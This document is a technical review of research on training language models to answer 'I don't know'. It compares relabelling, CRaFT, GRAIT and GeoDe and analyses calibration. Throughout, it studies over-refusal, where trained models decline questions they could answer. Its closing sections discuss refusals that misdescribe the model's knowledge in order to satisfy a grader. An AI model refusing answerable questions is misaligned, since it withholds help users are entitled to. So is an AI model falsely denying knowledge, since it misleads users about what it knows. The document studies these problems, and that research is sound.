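Yang and colleagues included a baseline that isolates the effect of gold answers. It used the same 8,000 questions as Absolute, their recipe that keeps one correct sample, but paired the unknown questions with gold answers instead of refusals. The unknown questions made up about a quarter of the training set.

On the easy PKQA questions, accuracy fell from 100% to 87.7% after training on gold answers and to 95.9% after training with refusals (Absolute). Any change to the model was likely to lower accuracy somewhat, because the researchers had selected questions the original model got right, and just changing the prompt lowered it to 96.8%. The accuracy figures also count a right answer as correct when it comes with an apology. Absolute used a refusal phrase on 8% of the questions, so at most 92% of its replies were right answers without one. The two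 trained models differ more clearly in their errors. The model trained on gold answers never refused, so 12.3% of its replies were wrong, compared with at most 4.1% for Absolute.

The gold answers also added no measurable knowledge. On TriviaQA, the source of the training questions, accuracy was 71.5% with gold answers and 71.3% with refusals, both slightly below the original model's 73.7%.

Two other groups compared the same choices. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers in the unknown half of a training set with "I don't know". In *CalibraRL*, Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to answer everything, with an R-Tuning baseline that teaches it to refuse. The *CalibraRL* models also had retrieved Wikipedia passages, and their figures are averages over three question sets. The table shows both groups' results converted to percentages of all test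 questions.

| Experiment | Targets for unknown questions | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues, early stopping | gold answers | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| Gekhman and colleagues, early stopping | refusals | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| Gekhman and colleagues, 50 passes | gold answers | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| Gekhman and colleagues, 50 passes | refusals | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |
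| *CalibraRL*, Llama 3 8B | gold answers | 47.2 | 52.6 | 0.2 |
| *CalibraRL*, Llama 3 8B | refusals | 30.5 | 16.1 | 53.4 |
| *CalibraRL*, Qwen2.5 7B | gold answers | 45.4 | 53.8 | 0.8 |
| *CalibraRL*, Qwen2.5 7B | refusals | 36.1 | 22.7 | 41.2 |

In every comparison, refusals removed some right answers but two to nine times as many wrong ones. They have a net benefit if a wrong answer does at least 0.1 to 0.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good, depending on the experiment. Gekhman and colleagues' relabelled model was 61.8% accurate on the questions it answered, both with early stopping and after 50 passes through the training data, while the model trained on gold answers became less accurate with the longer training.

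### The same problem inside long answers

Becker and colleagues tested the effect of unknown facts on longer answers. Their method, Recall Rewrite, removes claims a model cannot recall, but it also changes other things, including how many refusals the model trains on. They therefore built three more training sets, each with the same prompts, 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The sets differed only in how many of the answers' factual claims the model already knew.

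They then asked each model for 500 biographies and for descriptions of the 500 entities in WildHalu.

| Known claims in training | Refusals, biographies | Supported claims, biographies | Share supported, biographies | Refusals, WildHalu | Share supported, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 97 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 45 | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 22 | 79.0% |

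All three models trained on the same number of refusals, but the first refused to write 214 biographies and the others refused hardly any. Training answers containing claims the model doesn't know seem to cancel the effect of refusals elsewhere in the set. This fits Kang and colleagues' explanation, because the other two models had also learned to produce detailed answers about unfamiliar subjects. A developer who trains a model on refusals for some questions it can't answer and gold answers for others could also end up with a model that rarely refuses.

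Raising the share of unknown claims from half to all made little further difference to accuracy. The training answers also varied in length, from an average of 16.5 claims in the first set to 12.6 in the last, so the comparison does not fully control for length.

The paper's main score, FActScore, exaggerates the benefit. It averages the share of supported claims over all prompts and counts each refusal as fully supported, so a model that refused every biography would score 100%. Recall Rewrite raised the score on biographies from 34.1% to 76.4%, but about half of its replies were refusals, which contributed about 50 of those 76.4 points. The biographies it wrote averaged about 52%, compared with about 34% after ordinary fine-tuning. Part of that improvement may also come from refusing to write about the most obscure people.

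Refusals also explain why the number of supported claims on biographies fell by about half. With the editing, the model wrote only half as many biographies, but each still averaged about ten supported claims. On WildHalu, the answers themselves contained fewer supported claims, falling from an average of about 16 to 14. Becker and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo 3 7B, another open model, and found a similar trade-off. The share of claims in biographies that were supported rose from 37% to 47%, while the number of supported claims fell from 5,347 to 3,730.

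Removing unknown claims also made the original Qwen model refuse more answerable questions. One test mixed ordinary questions with versions in which invented words replaced some of the nouns. The model's refusal rate rose from 51% to 79% on the altered questions and from about 24% to 47% on the ordinary ones.

### What the training loss does to the refusal rate

The effect of substitution on calibration follows from the training loss, called *cross-entropy*. For a single question with mixed targets, the loss was lowest when the model answered as often as its targets did. The same holds for a group of questions that the model cannot tell apart, in the sense that nothing in them shows which ones it will get right. If r is the share of refusals among the group's targets and q is the probability that the model refuses, the slope of the loss is

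−r/q + (1 − r)/(1 − q),

which is zero when q = r. Training therefore drives the refusal probability towards the share of refusals in the group, which is Kang and colleagues' blind guess reduced to two options.

Suppose the model gets each question in the group right 30% of the time, and the developers draw ten samples per question. Per-sample relabelling turns 70% of the targets into refusals, so the model learns to refuse 70% of the time. If the developers instead write refusals only for questions where every sample is wrong, and replace wrong samples with correct answers for the rest, only about 3% of the questions (0.7^10) get refusals. The model then learns to answer about 97% of the time.

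Sampled at temperature 1 on 100 new questions of the same kind, the first model would refuse 70, get 9 right and get 21 wrong. The second would refuse 3, get 29 right and get 68 wrong. Each model gets only about 30% of the questions it answers right, because neither can distinguish the questions it would get right from the others in the group. At temperature zero, the first model would refuse all 100 questions and the second would answer all of them.

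The probability of answering can be read as confidence. For questions the model gets right 30% of the time, per-sample relabelling makes this probability 30%, so it is calibrated. Substitution makes it 97% for the same questions. The table gives the same calculation for other questions, also with ten samples each.

| Model is right | Answers after per-sample relabelling | Answers after substitution | Excess confidence after substitution |
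|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 5% | 40% | 35 points |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 55 points |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | 67 points |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 50 points |
| 70% | 70% | almost 100% | 30 points |
| 90% | 90% | almost 100% | 10 points |

Drawing more samples per question makes this worse. With 256 samples, a question the model gets right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one correct sample, in which case substitution trains the model to answer it. Keeping a single correct sample under the same rule has the same effect on the refusal rate, so the problem is not unique to substitution.

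The table assumes that developers write ten refusals for each unknown question, to match the ten answers for each known one. If they write only one, refusals make up 0.3% of the targets in the 30% group.

The probabilities of the answers themselves can behave differently. Cross-entropy penalises unjustified confidence, so training on correct answers initially pushes the model to give each city roughly the probability that it is correct. Over many passes, the model can memorise the training answers and become nearly certain of them, and some of that certainty may carry over to new questions. This is another reason to stop training early. But a user who reads a plain "Chicago" doesn't see these probabilities, and can tell only that the model answered instead of saying "I don't know".

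### What would reduce the overconfidence

The 30% figure assumes that fine-tuning adds no knowledge. If substitution raised the model's accuracy on new questions to 60%, the excess confidence would shrink from 67 to 37 points. Such gains are possible when the model partly knows the facts. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, training on facts that the model sometimes ranked first raised accuracy on similar test questions to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% for training on its best-known facts.

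Teaching missing facts is harder. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, turned training examples into multiple-choice questions and tested models on them after fine-tuning. On average, the models consistently failed on 15.3% of the examples they had trained on. Missing background knowledge was one of five causes, and longer fine-tuning did little to fix it. The researchers had more success when they continued pre-training on general text mixed with about twenty documents on each unfamiliar entity. After another round of fine-tuning, accuracy on medical, legal and financial tests was 9 to 14 points higher. A single gold answer gives the model much less to learn from, and even if the model memorises it, users will mostly ask about other things.

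Including a confidence level with each answer also avoids the problem. A model that outputs "I'm about 30% confident, and the answer is St. Louis" can answer 97% of these questions and still be calibrated, provided the stated confidence matches how often it is right on new questions.

A stricter cut-off also helps. If a question counts as known only when at least five of ten samples are correct, the model learns to answer about 15% of the questions it gets right 30% of the time, and about 95% of those it gets right 70% of the time. These rates do not match its accuracy either, but they are close to the best policy when a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains.

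### When users ask different questions

A refusal rate that suits the training questions can be wrong for the questions people ask. Suppose the model cannot distinguish two kinds of history question, and gets 80% of one kind right but only 10% of the other. The training set has equal numbers of each, so per-sample relabelling teaches it to answer 45% of the questions of each kind. If only a tenth of users' questions are the easier kind, the model still answers 45% of them, though it would get only 17% right if it answered them all. If nine-tenths are easier, that figure rises to 73%, but the model still refuses more than half.

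Developers who tune the share of refusals tune it for a particular mix of questions. *FinRAG-12B* (2026), which describes a model that answers banking questions from retrieved documents, reports testing shares from 10% to 30%. A share of 22% gave the best balance, and above 26% the model refused too many questions that it could have answered from the documents. A bank with different customers or a better search system might need a different share.

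The shift can be unpredictable on new question sets. *Purging the Gray Zone* trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B on TriviaQA using a version of R-Tuning, with refusals as the targets for wrong answers. The two models were about equally good at refusing unknown TriviaQA questions. On the much harder SimpleQA, the published scores imply that Llama refused over nine-tenths of the questions it could not answer, while Qwen refused only about half.

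Yang and colleagues' per-sample model likewise over-refused more on Non-AmbigQA than on TriviaQA, where it had trained.

Adjusting the confidence scores after training does not solve this either. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-14B whether each of its own answers was true. They used 500 TriviaQA questions to fit a curve that converted the difference between the model's scores for the tokens "True" and "False" into a probability that the answer was right. They released an answer only if this probability was above a threshold t. They scored the results much as Kalai and colleagues propose, so answering raised the expected score only when the true probability of being right was above t.

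They then applied the same curve to NQ-Open, a set of Google searches, with thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The average score was below zero, so refusing every question would have scored higher. The released answers must have been right less often than required at one or both thresholds. Exact-match grading may explain some of the shortfall.

Terven and colleagues also trained a separate component to judge the answers. On TriviaQA, it released 31% of the answers with an error rate of 14.5%, compared with 20% and 23.0% for the fitted curve. It also beat the curve on NQ-Open, but did worse than refusing everything. A rising curve changes the probabilities without changing the order of the answers, so it can correct overconfidence but cannot help the model distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The trained component could improve the order, but its probabilities still came from TriviaQA.

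### Measurements of calibration

Researchers often measure calibration with the *expected calibration error*. They sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, and the other two terms are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Zero is perfect. If a model is 90% confident in every answer and gets 60% right, its error is 0.3.

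*RefusalBench* (2025) reports calibration error for existing models that answer questions from supplied documents, some of which the researchers had altered so that the model should refuse. The models' stated confidence had errors of 0.23 to 0.52 on refusals and 0.41 to 0.58 on answers. They gave more than 73% of their replies the highest possible confidence, although only 40–69% were right. These are general-purpose models, so the figures show how poor calibration can be but not how relabelling affects it.

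The *CalibraRL* experiments come closer to testing the prediction that substitution makes a model more overconfident than per-sample relabelling. Zhang and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the average probability of the tokens in its answer. For Llama 3 8B, their reward-based training reduced the calibration error from 0.32 to 0.19 on Natural Questions, from 0.15 to 0.13 on TriviaQA, and from 0.43 to 0.35 on HotpotQA, but they did not report the error for their relabelled baseline. Yang and colleagues considered calibration outside the scope of their work, so the prediction still needs a direct test.

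Such a test would have to account for the questions each model refuses, because Zhang and colleagues measure calibration error only on the answers a model gives. Suppose a model is 80% confident in every answer and 47% of its answers are right, so its error is 0.33. If it learns to refuse many of the questions it would get wrong, and 63% of its remaining answers are right, the error falls to 0.17, although its confidence in each answer has not changed.

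## Why trained models refuse questions they could answer

Nearly every relabelled model refuses some questions it used to get right. A strict cut-off and too many refusals in the training set explain part of this. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, propose two further causes. Questions that the model represents similarly can get opposite labels, and some labels go out of date while the model trains. Their method, CRaFT, tries to leave such questions out of the training set.

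### Opposite labels for similar questions

Suppose a model always names London as host of the 1908 Olympics but seldom names St. Louis for 1904. Relabelling then trains it to answer the first question and refuse the second, although the two differ by only one digit. If the model represents the questions almost identically, it will struggle to learn both targets. Zhu and colleagues call this a *static conflict*.

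To measure such conflicts, they use the model's *hidden state*, the long list of numbers into which it converts a question. They compare the final-layer states of two questions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Their Conflict Rate for Similar Samples is

CRSS = (unknown questions with a known question more similar than τ) / (all unknown questions),

with τ set at 0.97. If 300 of 1,000 unknown questions have such a neighbour, the rate is 30%. Zhu and colleagues found substantial rates for several models and datasets when accuracy alone determined the labels. The rate looks only for the nearest known question, so adding known questions can raise it even if the labels are no more contradictory.

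When a group of questions has conflicting targets, the model learns to refuse them as often as the targets do, so the conflict does not by itself favour refusal. Zhu and colleagues trained on four refusals for every answer. On a group with that mix, the model would refuse 80% of the time at temperature 1 and always at temperature zero. With four answers for every refusal, the same conflict would produce wrong answers instead. In experiments in *Purging the Gray Zone* that fixed the training set at 20,000 questions, a larger share of known questions led to more right answers and more wrong ones.

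As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues select questions by *certainty* as well as correctness, where certainty means how far the model's answers agree. They argue that certainty changes gradually between similar questions, whereas correctness can jump. This contrast is doubtful for multiple-choice questions, because their correctness score there is the probability of the right option, which also changes gradually. A simpler explanation is that correctness depends on the gold answer, which the model has no access to. The model can be equally uncertain about two questions and happen to guess right on only one.

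### Labels that go out of date

Builders label the questions before training, but training changes what the model can answer. Zhu and colleagues call the resulting mismatch a *dynamic conflict*. They looked for it by giving Llama 3 8B a trial round of fine-tuning on 1,000 MMLU questions that it already answered correctly with near certainty. Before this training, the model's correctness was below 0.5 on 5,175 MMLU questions. Afterward, its correctness was higher on 3,571 of them (69%).

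That figure overstates how many labels became wrong, because it counts even a rise in probability from 0.10 to 0.11 as an improvement. Among the 8,867 questions that started at 0.5 or above, only 13% improved. Low probabilities rose while most high ones did not, which would also happen if the training had just spread the model's probabilities more evenly over the options.

On TriviaQA, correctness was measured as the share of right answers in ten samples, and it rose for about 12% of the unknown questions after the same amount of trial training. Some of those increases could be due to chance. If the model's true rate on the 1904 question is 30%, a second batch of ten samples will contain more than three right answers 35% of the time, even without the trial training.

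There is better evidence that a model's judgement of what it knows can lag behind its knowledge. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, trained seven models on gold answers and measured how well each could predict whether it would answer a question correctly. All seven answered more accurately after training, but six got worse at these predictions. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B gave a question it could answer a higher score than one it couldn't 74% of the time. This fell to 52% after training, little better than chance. When the models were retrained to make these predictions after learning the new facts, all seven predicted better than they had at the start.

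Fu and colleagues also developed a way to keep the labels current. They sample the model's answers, replace only the wrong words with the gold answer, and save copies of the model as it learns. They then train the judgement on every copy, with labels for what that copy can answer. This raised the score on new TriviaQA questions from 60% to 77%. Over three rounds of new facts, a judgement trained only in the first round fell from 80% to 75%, while one retrained each round stayed at 80%.

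Ordinary relabelling should cause less of this problem, because the model isn't trained on the answers to the questions it learns to refuse. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, teaching the model the answers raised its accuracy on the training questions from 68% to 97%, but on new questions only from 67.2% to 67.9%. Developers who want to teach facts as well as refusals should teach the facts first, then sample the model's answers to create the labels. Reward-based training can avoid outdated labels by grading the answers the model gives during training.

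### How CRaFT chooses its training questions

CRaFT has six steps:

1. Score every question for correctness and certainty. For open questions, correctness is the expected accuracy over ten answers at temperature 1, and certainty is the average similarity between pairs of answers, as judged by a separate small model. For multiple-choice questions, correctness is the probability of the right option, and certainty is the entropy of the options with its sign reversed. With four options, it runs from −1.39 for an even spread to 0 for complete certainty.
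2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on questions with very high correctness and certainty. This is the trial round, which the paper calls *rehearsal training*.
3. Score the copy on every question and compute the change in correctness, which is correctness after the trial minus correctness before it. The paper's printed formula subtracts the original model's certainty instead, apparently by mistake.
4. Drop the unknown questions whose correctness rose.
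5. From what remains, keep the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown questions with the lowest.
6. Write refusals for the unknown questions, set the copy aside and fine-tune the original model.

Here are four questions with invented scores, a cut-off of 0.5, and room for one answer and one refusal:

| Question | Right before | Certainty | Right after trial | Change | Target by accuracy alone | CRaFT |
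|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host of the 1908 Summer Olympics | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 10 of 10 | 0 | answer | answer |
| Host of the 1920 Summer Olympics | 6 of 10 | 0.55 | 7 of 10 | +0.1 | answer | dropped: too uncertain |
| Host of the 1904 Summer Olympics | 3 of 10 | 0.50 | 6 of 10 | +0.3 | refusal | dropped: correctness rose |
| Designer of the 1932 Winter Olympics poster | 0 of 10 | 0.20 | 0 of 10 | 0 | refusal | refusal |

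If accuracy alone sets the targets, the 1920 and 1904 questions get opposite ones, even though the model is about equally unsure of both. The refusal for 1904 is also out of date by the end of the trial. CRaFT trains on neither question.

The paper's pseudocode would drop the poster question too, because it keeps an unknown question only if its correctness fell. If none of a question's sampled answers are right, its correctness is already zero and cannot fall, so this rule would discard the clearest unknown questions. A diagram in the paper excludes only questions whose correctness rose, which makes more sense.

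Choosing unknown questions on which the model has low certainty leaves the training set with few refusals for errors that the model repeats with confidence, such as answering "Chicago" ten times out of ten.

### CRaFT's results

Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B chat models on either 5,000 MMLU questions or 10,000 TriviaQA questions. They also tested each filter alone. These are the results for Llama 3, as percentages of all test questions, with refusals making up the rest. The Natural Questions columns show results for the models trained on TriviaQA.

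| Method | Right, MMLU | Wrong, MMLU | Right, TriviaQA | Wrong, TriviaQA | Right, Natural Questions | Wrong, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8 | 33.1 | 66.8 | 33.2 | 40.3 | 59.7 |
| Prompt that allows refusal | 50.0 | 17.0 | 53.9 | 20.8 | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| Labels by accuracy alone | 63.9 | 21.6 | 45.4 | 13.2 | 17.2 | 25.6 |
| Certainty filter only | 57.5 | 15.3 | 49.1 | 18.0 | 22.3 | 41.6 |
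| Trial-training filter only | 62.1 | 18.4 | 43.0 | 11.2 | 15.8 | 23.5 |
| CRaFT (both filters) | 53.3 | 9.6 | 43.5 | 10.9 | 19.0 | 27.5 |

On MMLU, a model trained with CRaFT gave wrong answers 12 percentage points less often than one trained on labels based on accuracy alone, and right answers 10.6 points less often. That is a net gain if a wrong answer does at least 0.9 times as much harm as a right answer does good. CRaFT's extra refusals were better targeted than random ones. If the accuracy-only model had refused at random until its share of wrong replies fell to CRaFT's 9.6%, only 28% of its replies would have been right.

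CRaFT was meant to reduce over-refusal, but models trained with it usually refused more questions than models trained with accuracy-only labels. Across two models and four test sets, CRaFT had the better summary score in all eight comparisons. In seven of them, however, the CRaFT-trained model refused more questions and got fewer right.

On TriviaQA, the certainty filter alone raised right answers by about four points for both models, which supports the idea that conflicting labels cause over-refusal on open questions. Wrong answers also rose, by 2.2 points for Llama 2 and 4.8 for Llama 3. The trial-training filter alone lowered right answers in all eight comparisons. If stale labels were a major cause of over-refusal, removing them should have raised right answers.

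*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) combined CRaFT with training to refuse dangerous requests, and the order of the two made a large difference. Models that had safety training first got fewer knowledge questions right and lost general ability, while those that had CRaFT first learned both kinds of refusal and largely kept their other skills.

### Removing the gray zone

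*Purging the Gray Zone* also leaves out doubtful questions, but identifies them from the model's hidden state. Its method, GeoDe, begins with 10,000 TriviaQA questions, which the model answers. The researchers then train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the hidden state whether the answer will be right. The probe divides the space of hidden states with a flat boundary, and the signed distance of a state x from it is

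d = (w · x + b) / ‖w‖,

where w and b are numbers learned in training. Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the calculation. If w is (3, 4) and b is −5, the state (3, 2) lies 2.4 from the boundary and (1, 0.6) only 0.08.

The researchers compute this distance for the remaining TriviaQA questions and keep the quarter farthest from the boundary. Questions on the positive side get the correct answer as their target, and those on the negative side get a refusal. The discarded questions near the boundary include the "gray zone", where known and unknown questions overlap. Lucky guesses and badly formatted answers may have given some of these questions the wrong label.

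The main score, reliability, combines how well a model answers known questions with how well it refuses unknown ones, and a low result on either lowers the score. These scores are for Qwen3-8B, with GeoDe reading the hidden state just before the model starts to answer.

| Training questions | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, labelled by accuracy (R-Tuning) | 75.0 | 58.7 |
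| Unfiltered, labelled by the probe | 73.3 | 59.4 |
| Only those with ten right or ten wrong samples | 76.2 | 60.0 |
| Farthest quarter (GeoDe) | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| Middle quarter | 74.6 | 58.4 |
| Nearest quarter | 73.2 | 58.0 |

The scores fall in the expected order, but the differences are small. Training on the nearest quarter, where the probe does little better than chance, scored only 1.8 points below R-Tuning on TriviaQA. This makes it hard to believe that the gray zone is the "core performance bottleneck", as the paper calls it. Keeping only questions whose ten samples were all right or all wrong gave almost half of GeoDe's improvement, and builders who have already drawn ten samples can do this without a probe.

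Filtering too heavily gave worse results than not filtering. When the researchers kept only the farthest 6.25% of the questions, reliability on TriviaQA fell to 68.1. When they kept 50% and 75%, it was 75.6 and 75.4, close to R-Tuning's score. The smallest set had fewer than 5,000 questions, so a lack of data may explain its poor result.

GeoDe also made over-refusal worse in one test. When the model received a document containing the answer, R-Tuning got 61.0% of the questions right and 11.8% wrong, while GeoDe got 51.5% right and 9.2% wrong. GeoDe therefore lost more than three right answers for each wrong one it avoided. A version that reads the hidden state after the model has answered lost only two for each wrong one avoided. With a misleading passage added, that version gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than R-Tuning.

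### Choosing refusals by their gradients

*GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) selects refusals by their effect on training. The *gradient* of an example shows how training on it would change the model's weights. The dot product of two examples' gradients measures how much learning one helps the model learn the other, and it is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction.

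GRAIT computes the gradient of a refusal for every question. It ranks the unknown questions by how well their gradients match the average for all unknown questions, and keeps the highest. Some of these refusals would also push the model to refuse known questions. To limit that, GRAIT subtracts each gradient's match with the average for known questions and weights the example by

exp(difference / 0.05),

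rescaled so that the average weight is 1. Suppose two refusals each match the unknown average at 0.90, but match the known average at 0.85 and 0.80. The differences are 0.05 and 0.10, so the weights are 0.54 and 1.46. The refusal that is less likely to spread to known questions counts nearly three times as much.

With Llama 3 on TriviaQA, GRAIT reduced wrong answers from 28.3% to 18.3% compared with labelling by accuracy alone, while right answers fell only from 56.6% to 55.3%. On MMLU, it reduced wrong answers by 14.7 percentage points but also reduced right answers by 13.5. On Natural Questions, GRAIT got 21.9% right and 38.8% wrong, while a prompt that allowed refusal got 31.1% right and 38.6% wrong without training.

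These TriviaQA models were trained with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, whereas the CRaFT experiments on TriviaQA updated the whole model. With accuracy-only labels, Llama 3 refused about 41% of TriviaQA questions after full training and 15% after LoRA. That gap is larger than the effect of either filter, so builders should check the training settings before attributing refusals to the labels.

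The weighting added little, between 0.3 and 1.7 points of right answers across the eight comparisons. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found something similar in tests on unanswerable questions. They used a related measure of influence to select 2.5% of the training examples. Deleting those examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects on refusal across four models. Rewriting their responses as refusals had a much stronger effect, so an example's target seems to matter more than its weight.

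Most of GRAIT's effect on MMLU seems to come from keeping only the known questions with the highest correctness. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues tried two alternatives with Llama 3, using the same method for choosing refusals.

| Known questions kept | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest correctness | 50.4% | 6.9% | 42.7% |
| Random | 61.4% | 20.5% | 18.1% |
| Lowest correctness | 64.0% | 25.3% | 10.7% |

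Choosing the known questions at random gave results close to those for accuracy-only labels (63.9% right and 21.6% wrong), even though the gradients still determined the refusals.

### What filtering gives up

The same table shows a drawback of clean labels. The training set whose known questions were least clear-cut should contain the most conflicts, but it produced the fewest refusals. One explanation is that filtering has the unintended effect of a stricter cut-off. A model trained on answers to questions it gets right half the time learns to answer when it is unsure. If the set contains only answers to questions the model always gets right and refusals for questions it usually gets wrong, it has no examples of what to do in between. With four refusals for every answer, it may well lean towards refusing.

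In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*, the small Llama model gave both right and wrong answers to 31% of the MedQA training questions and 45% of those from SciQ. A filter that requires unanimous samples would discard all of these questions, but Knowledge-Weighted Fine-Tuning keeps them at a reduced weight. On test questions, the trained model used its "I don't know" token less often as the original model's expected accuracy rose.

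Refusal examples that are too easy can also teach a model the wrong rule. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) trained a model to refuse when a supplied document does not support an answer. When the refusal examples used documents matched to the question, the model almost never gave an unsupported answer. When they used random wrong documents, it still gave one 67% of the time, because it had learned to associate refusal with something other than missing evidence. Hard examples of answerable questions mattered less, and removing 147 of them lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) likewise reports that extra data helps most when it targets the boundary where a model is failing, although this is a lesson from development, not a controlled result.

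Some over-refusal will probably remain whichever training questions the builders keep. In the *GRAIT* experiments, refusal examples that pushed the model harder to refuse unknown questions usually also pushed it harder to refuse known ones (correlation 0.89).

If three of a question's ten well-graded samples are right, dropping the question discards information that per-sample relabelling would keep. The CRaFT, GRAIT and GeoDe experiments did not include per-sample relabelling as a baseline. A fair comparison would include borderline questions in the test, adjust each model's refusal threshold until all the models gave the same share of wrong answers, and then count the right answers each model still gave.

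## Whether the learned refusal is honest

An over-refusal leaves the user without an answer, and its "I don't know" may also be false, because the model can produce the answer. When developers relabel sampled answers, they assign "I don't know" based on a grader's verdicts and never compare it with anything inside the model. A model trained on these targets could learn to report its own uncertainty, or it could learn only to predict which answers a grader would reject.

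When the grader is accurate, expecting to be marked wrong is nearly the same as not knowing, and someone who expects to be wrong can honestly say they don't know. The two differ when the grader makes predictable mistakes. In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*, the model trained on exact-match labels marked far more of its right answers "I don't know" than the one trained on a judge's labels. Both models started with the same knowledge, so the exact-match model had probably learned something about how strict text matching grades answers.

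### Three doubtful targets

Suppose a model wrongly names Chicago as the host of the 1904 Olympics in all ten samples. Relabelling changes its training target to "I don't know". If honesty means saying what one believes, and the model believes the host was Chicago, the honest reply is "Chicago". The refusal is true in one sense, since nobody can know something false. But the model can't detect that its answer is false, so the refusal would be true by accident.

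Now suppose the model answers "St. Louis" in two of ten samples. With a cut-off of 0.1, the target is "St. Louis" with no hedge, so the model learns to overclaim by stating flatly an answer it gives only 20% of the time. This is true even if the other eight samples are eight different cities, which would make St. Louis its best guess. If all eight are "Chicago", the target also contradicts the model's usual answer.

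One defence of answering without hedging is that people in a quiz give their best guess the same way. This defence is weaker for a model that sometimes refuses, because users will take an answer to mean that the model knows, when it means only that at least one sample in ten was right.

A model may also refuse a question and then answer it correctly when made to reply. In *CalibraRL*, Zhang and colleagues found questions that the model refused even though its other replies to them were almost always right, which is unlikely to be luck. Some such refusals come from a strict cut-off, which teaches a model to deny knowing things it usually gets right. Others may be sincere mistakes, as when a person says they have forgotten a name and then recalls it.

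The threshold for refusing can also be in the wrong place. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small model that had to judge whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It answered "yes" every time and scored 50%. Yet it leaned more strongly towards "yes" when the conclusion was valid, and moving the threshold between "yes" and "no" raised its accuracy to 81%. If an over-refusing model has the same fault, developers could recover many answers by moving its threshold, without teaching it anything new.

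### The charge of dishonesty

The argument against the labels is that they can teach a model to misdescribe itself to satisfy a grader. Suppose a model is asked ten times who hosted the 1908 Olympics and ten times who hosted the 1904 Olympics. It says "London" every time for 1908 and "Chicago" every time for 1904, and is equally confident in both. Chicago is wrong, so the targets are "London" and "I don't know". The model can't fit both targets by saying what it believes, but it can by saying what the grader would accept. A model that learns to do this might also misdescribe its beliefs on disputed questions, where the gold answer is only the dataset writer's opinion.

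One reply is that a model can't learn a distinction it can't detect. Suppose that when all ten samples agree, they are right 90% of the time, and builders write refusals for the other 10%. If the model can't tell those questions from the rest, training drives the refusal probability for the whole group towards 10%, and at temperature zero the model still answers all of them. The false denials would then be mostly noise, apart from any the model memorised.

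If the model can detect the difference, its state was not the same for both questions, and the refusal reflects that. There is some evidence for this. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, trained probes on the hidden states of four models to separate right answers from errors that a model repeats in every sample. The probes ranked the right answer higher 75–86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Semantic entropy, which relies on disagreement between samples, did so only 36–54% of the time. Adding the hidden state of a second model improved the probes further, so some of the evidence was missing from the first model's state, or at least harder to find there.

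A probe trained on gold answers will use anything that predicts errors, including the fact that a question belongs to a type the model often gets wrong. A refusal learned this way would mean "I'm often wrong about questions like this". That is reasonable to report, but "I don't know" suggests that the model has no answer to give.

Yang and colleagues admit that correctness is far from a perfect stand-in for knowledge. But they assume that most wrong answers to general trivia are made up, and that models generally don't give a wrong answer when they know the right one. If both assumptions hold, most "I don't know" answers are accurate.

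### Inventions or false beliefs

In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how many of a model's errors look like settled beliefs. They sampled several answers to each TriviaQA question and counted an error as "high-belief" if the samples agreed with each other more than they did on average when the model was right.

| Model | Wrong answers, share of all questions | High-belief errors, share of wrong answers | High-belief errors, share of all questions |
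|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | 17.1% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.8% | 32.1% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8% | 20.1% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 24.7% | 41.9% | 10.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.4% | 53.2% | 9.2% |

The assumption looks reasonable for the small models, which are close in size to those Yang and colleagues trained, but much weaker for the large ones. The result depends on how belief is measured, though. High-belief errors made up 53% of Llama 3.3 70B's mistakes when Xu and colleagues used agreement between samples, but 32% when they used the probability of the answer.

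Tan and colleagues found a similar trend with a stricter test, which counted an error only if the model's standard answer and fifteen further samples all meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the number of these errors stayed level or rose slightly with size, while other errors fell sharply. If the trend has continued in newer models, a flat "I don't know" misdescribes a growing share of the mistakes that remain.

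However, repeating an answer does not prove that a model believes it. Tan and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.5, which exaggerates agreement between answers. If a model chooses between two cities and gives Chicago a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1, sampling at 0.5 raises the chance of answering "Chicago" fifteen times in a row from about 4% to 40%, without changing the model's underlying preference.

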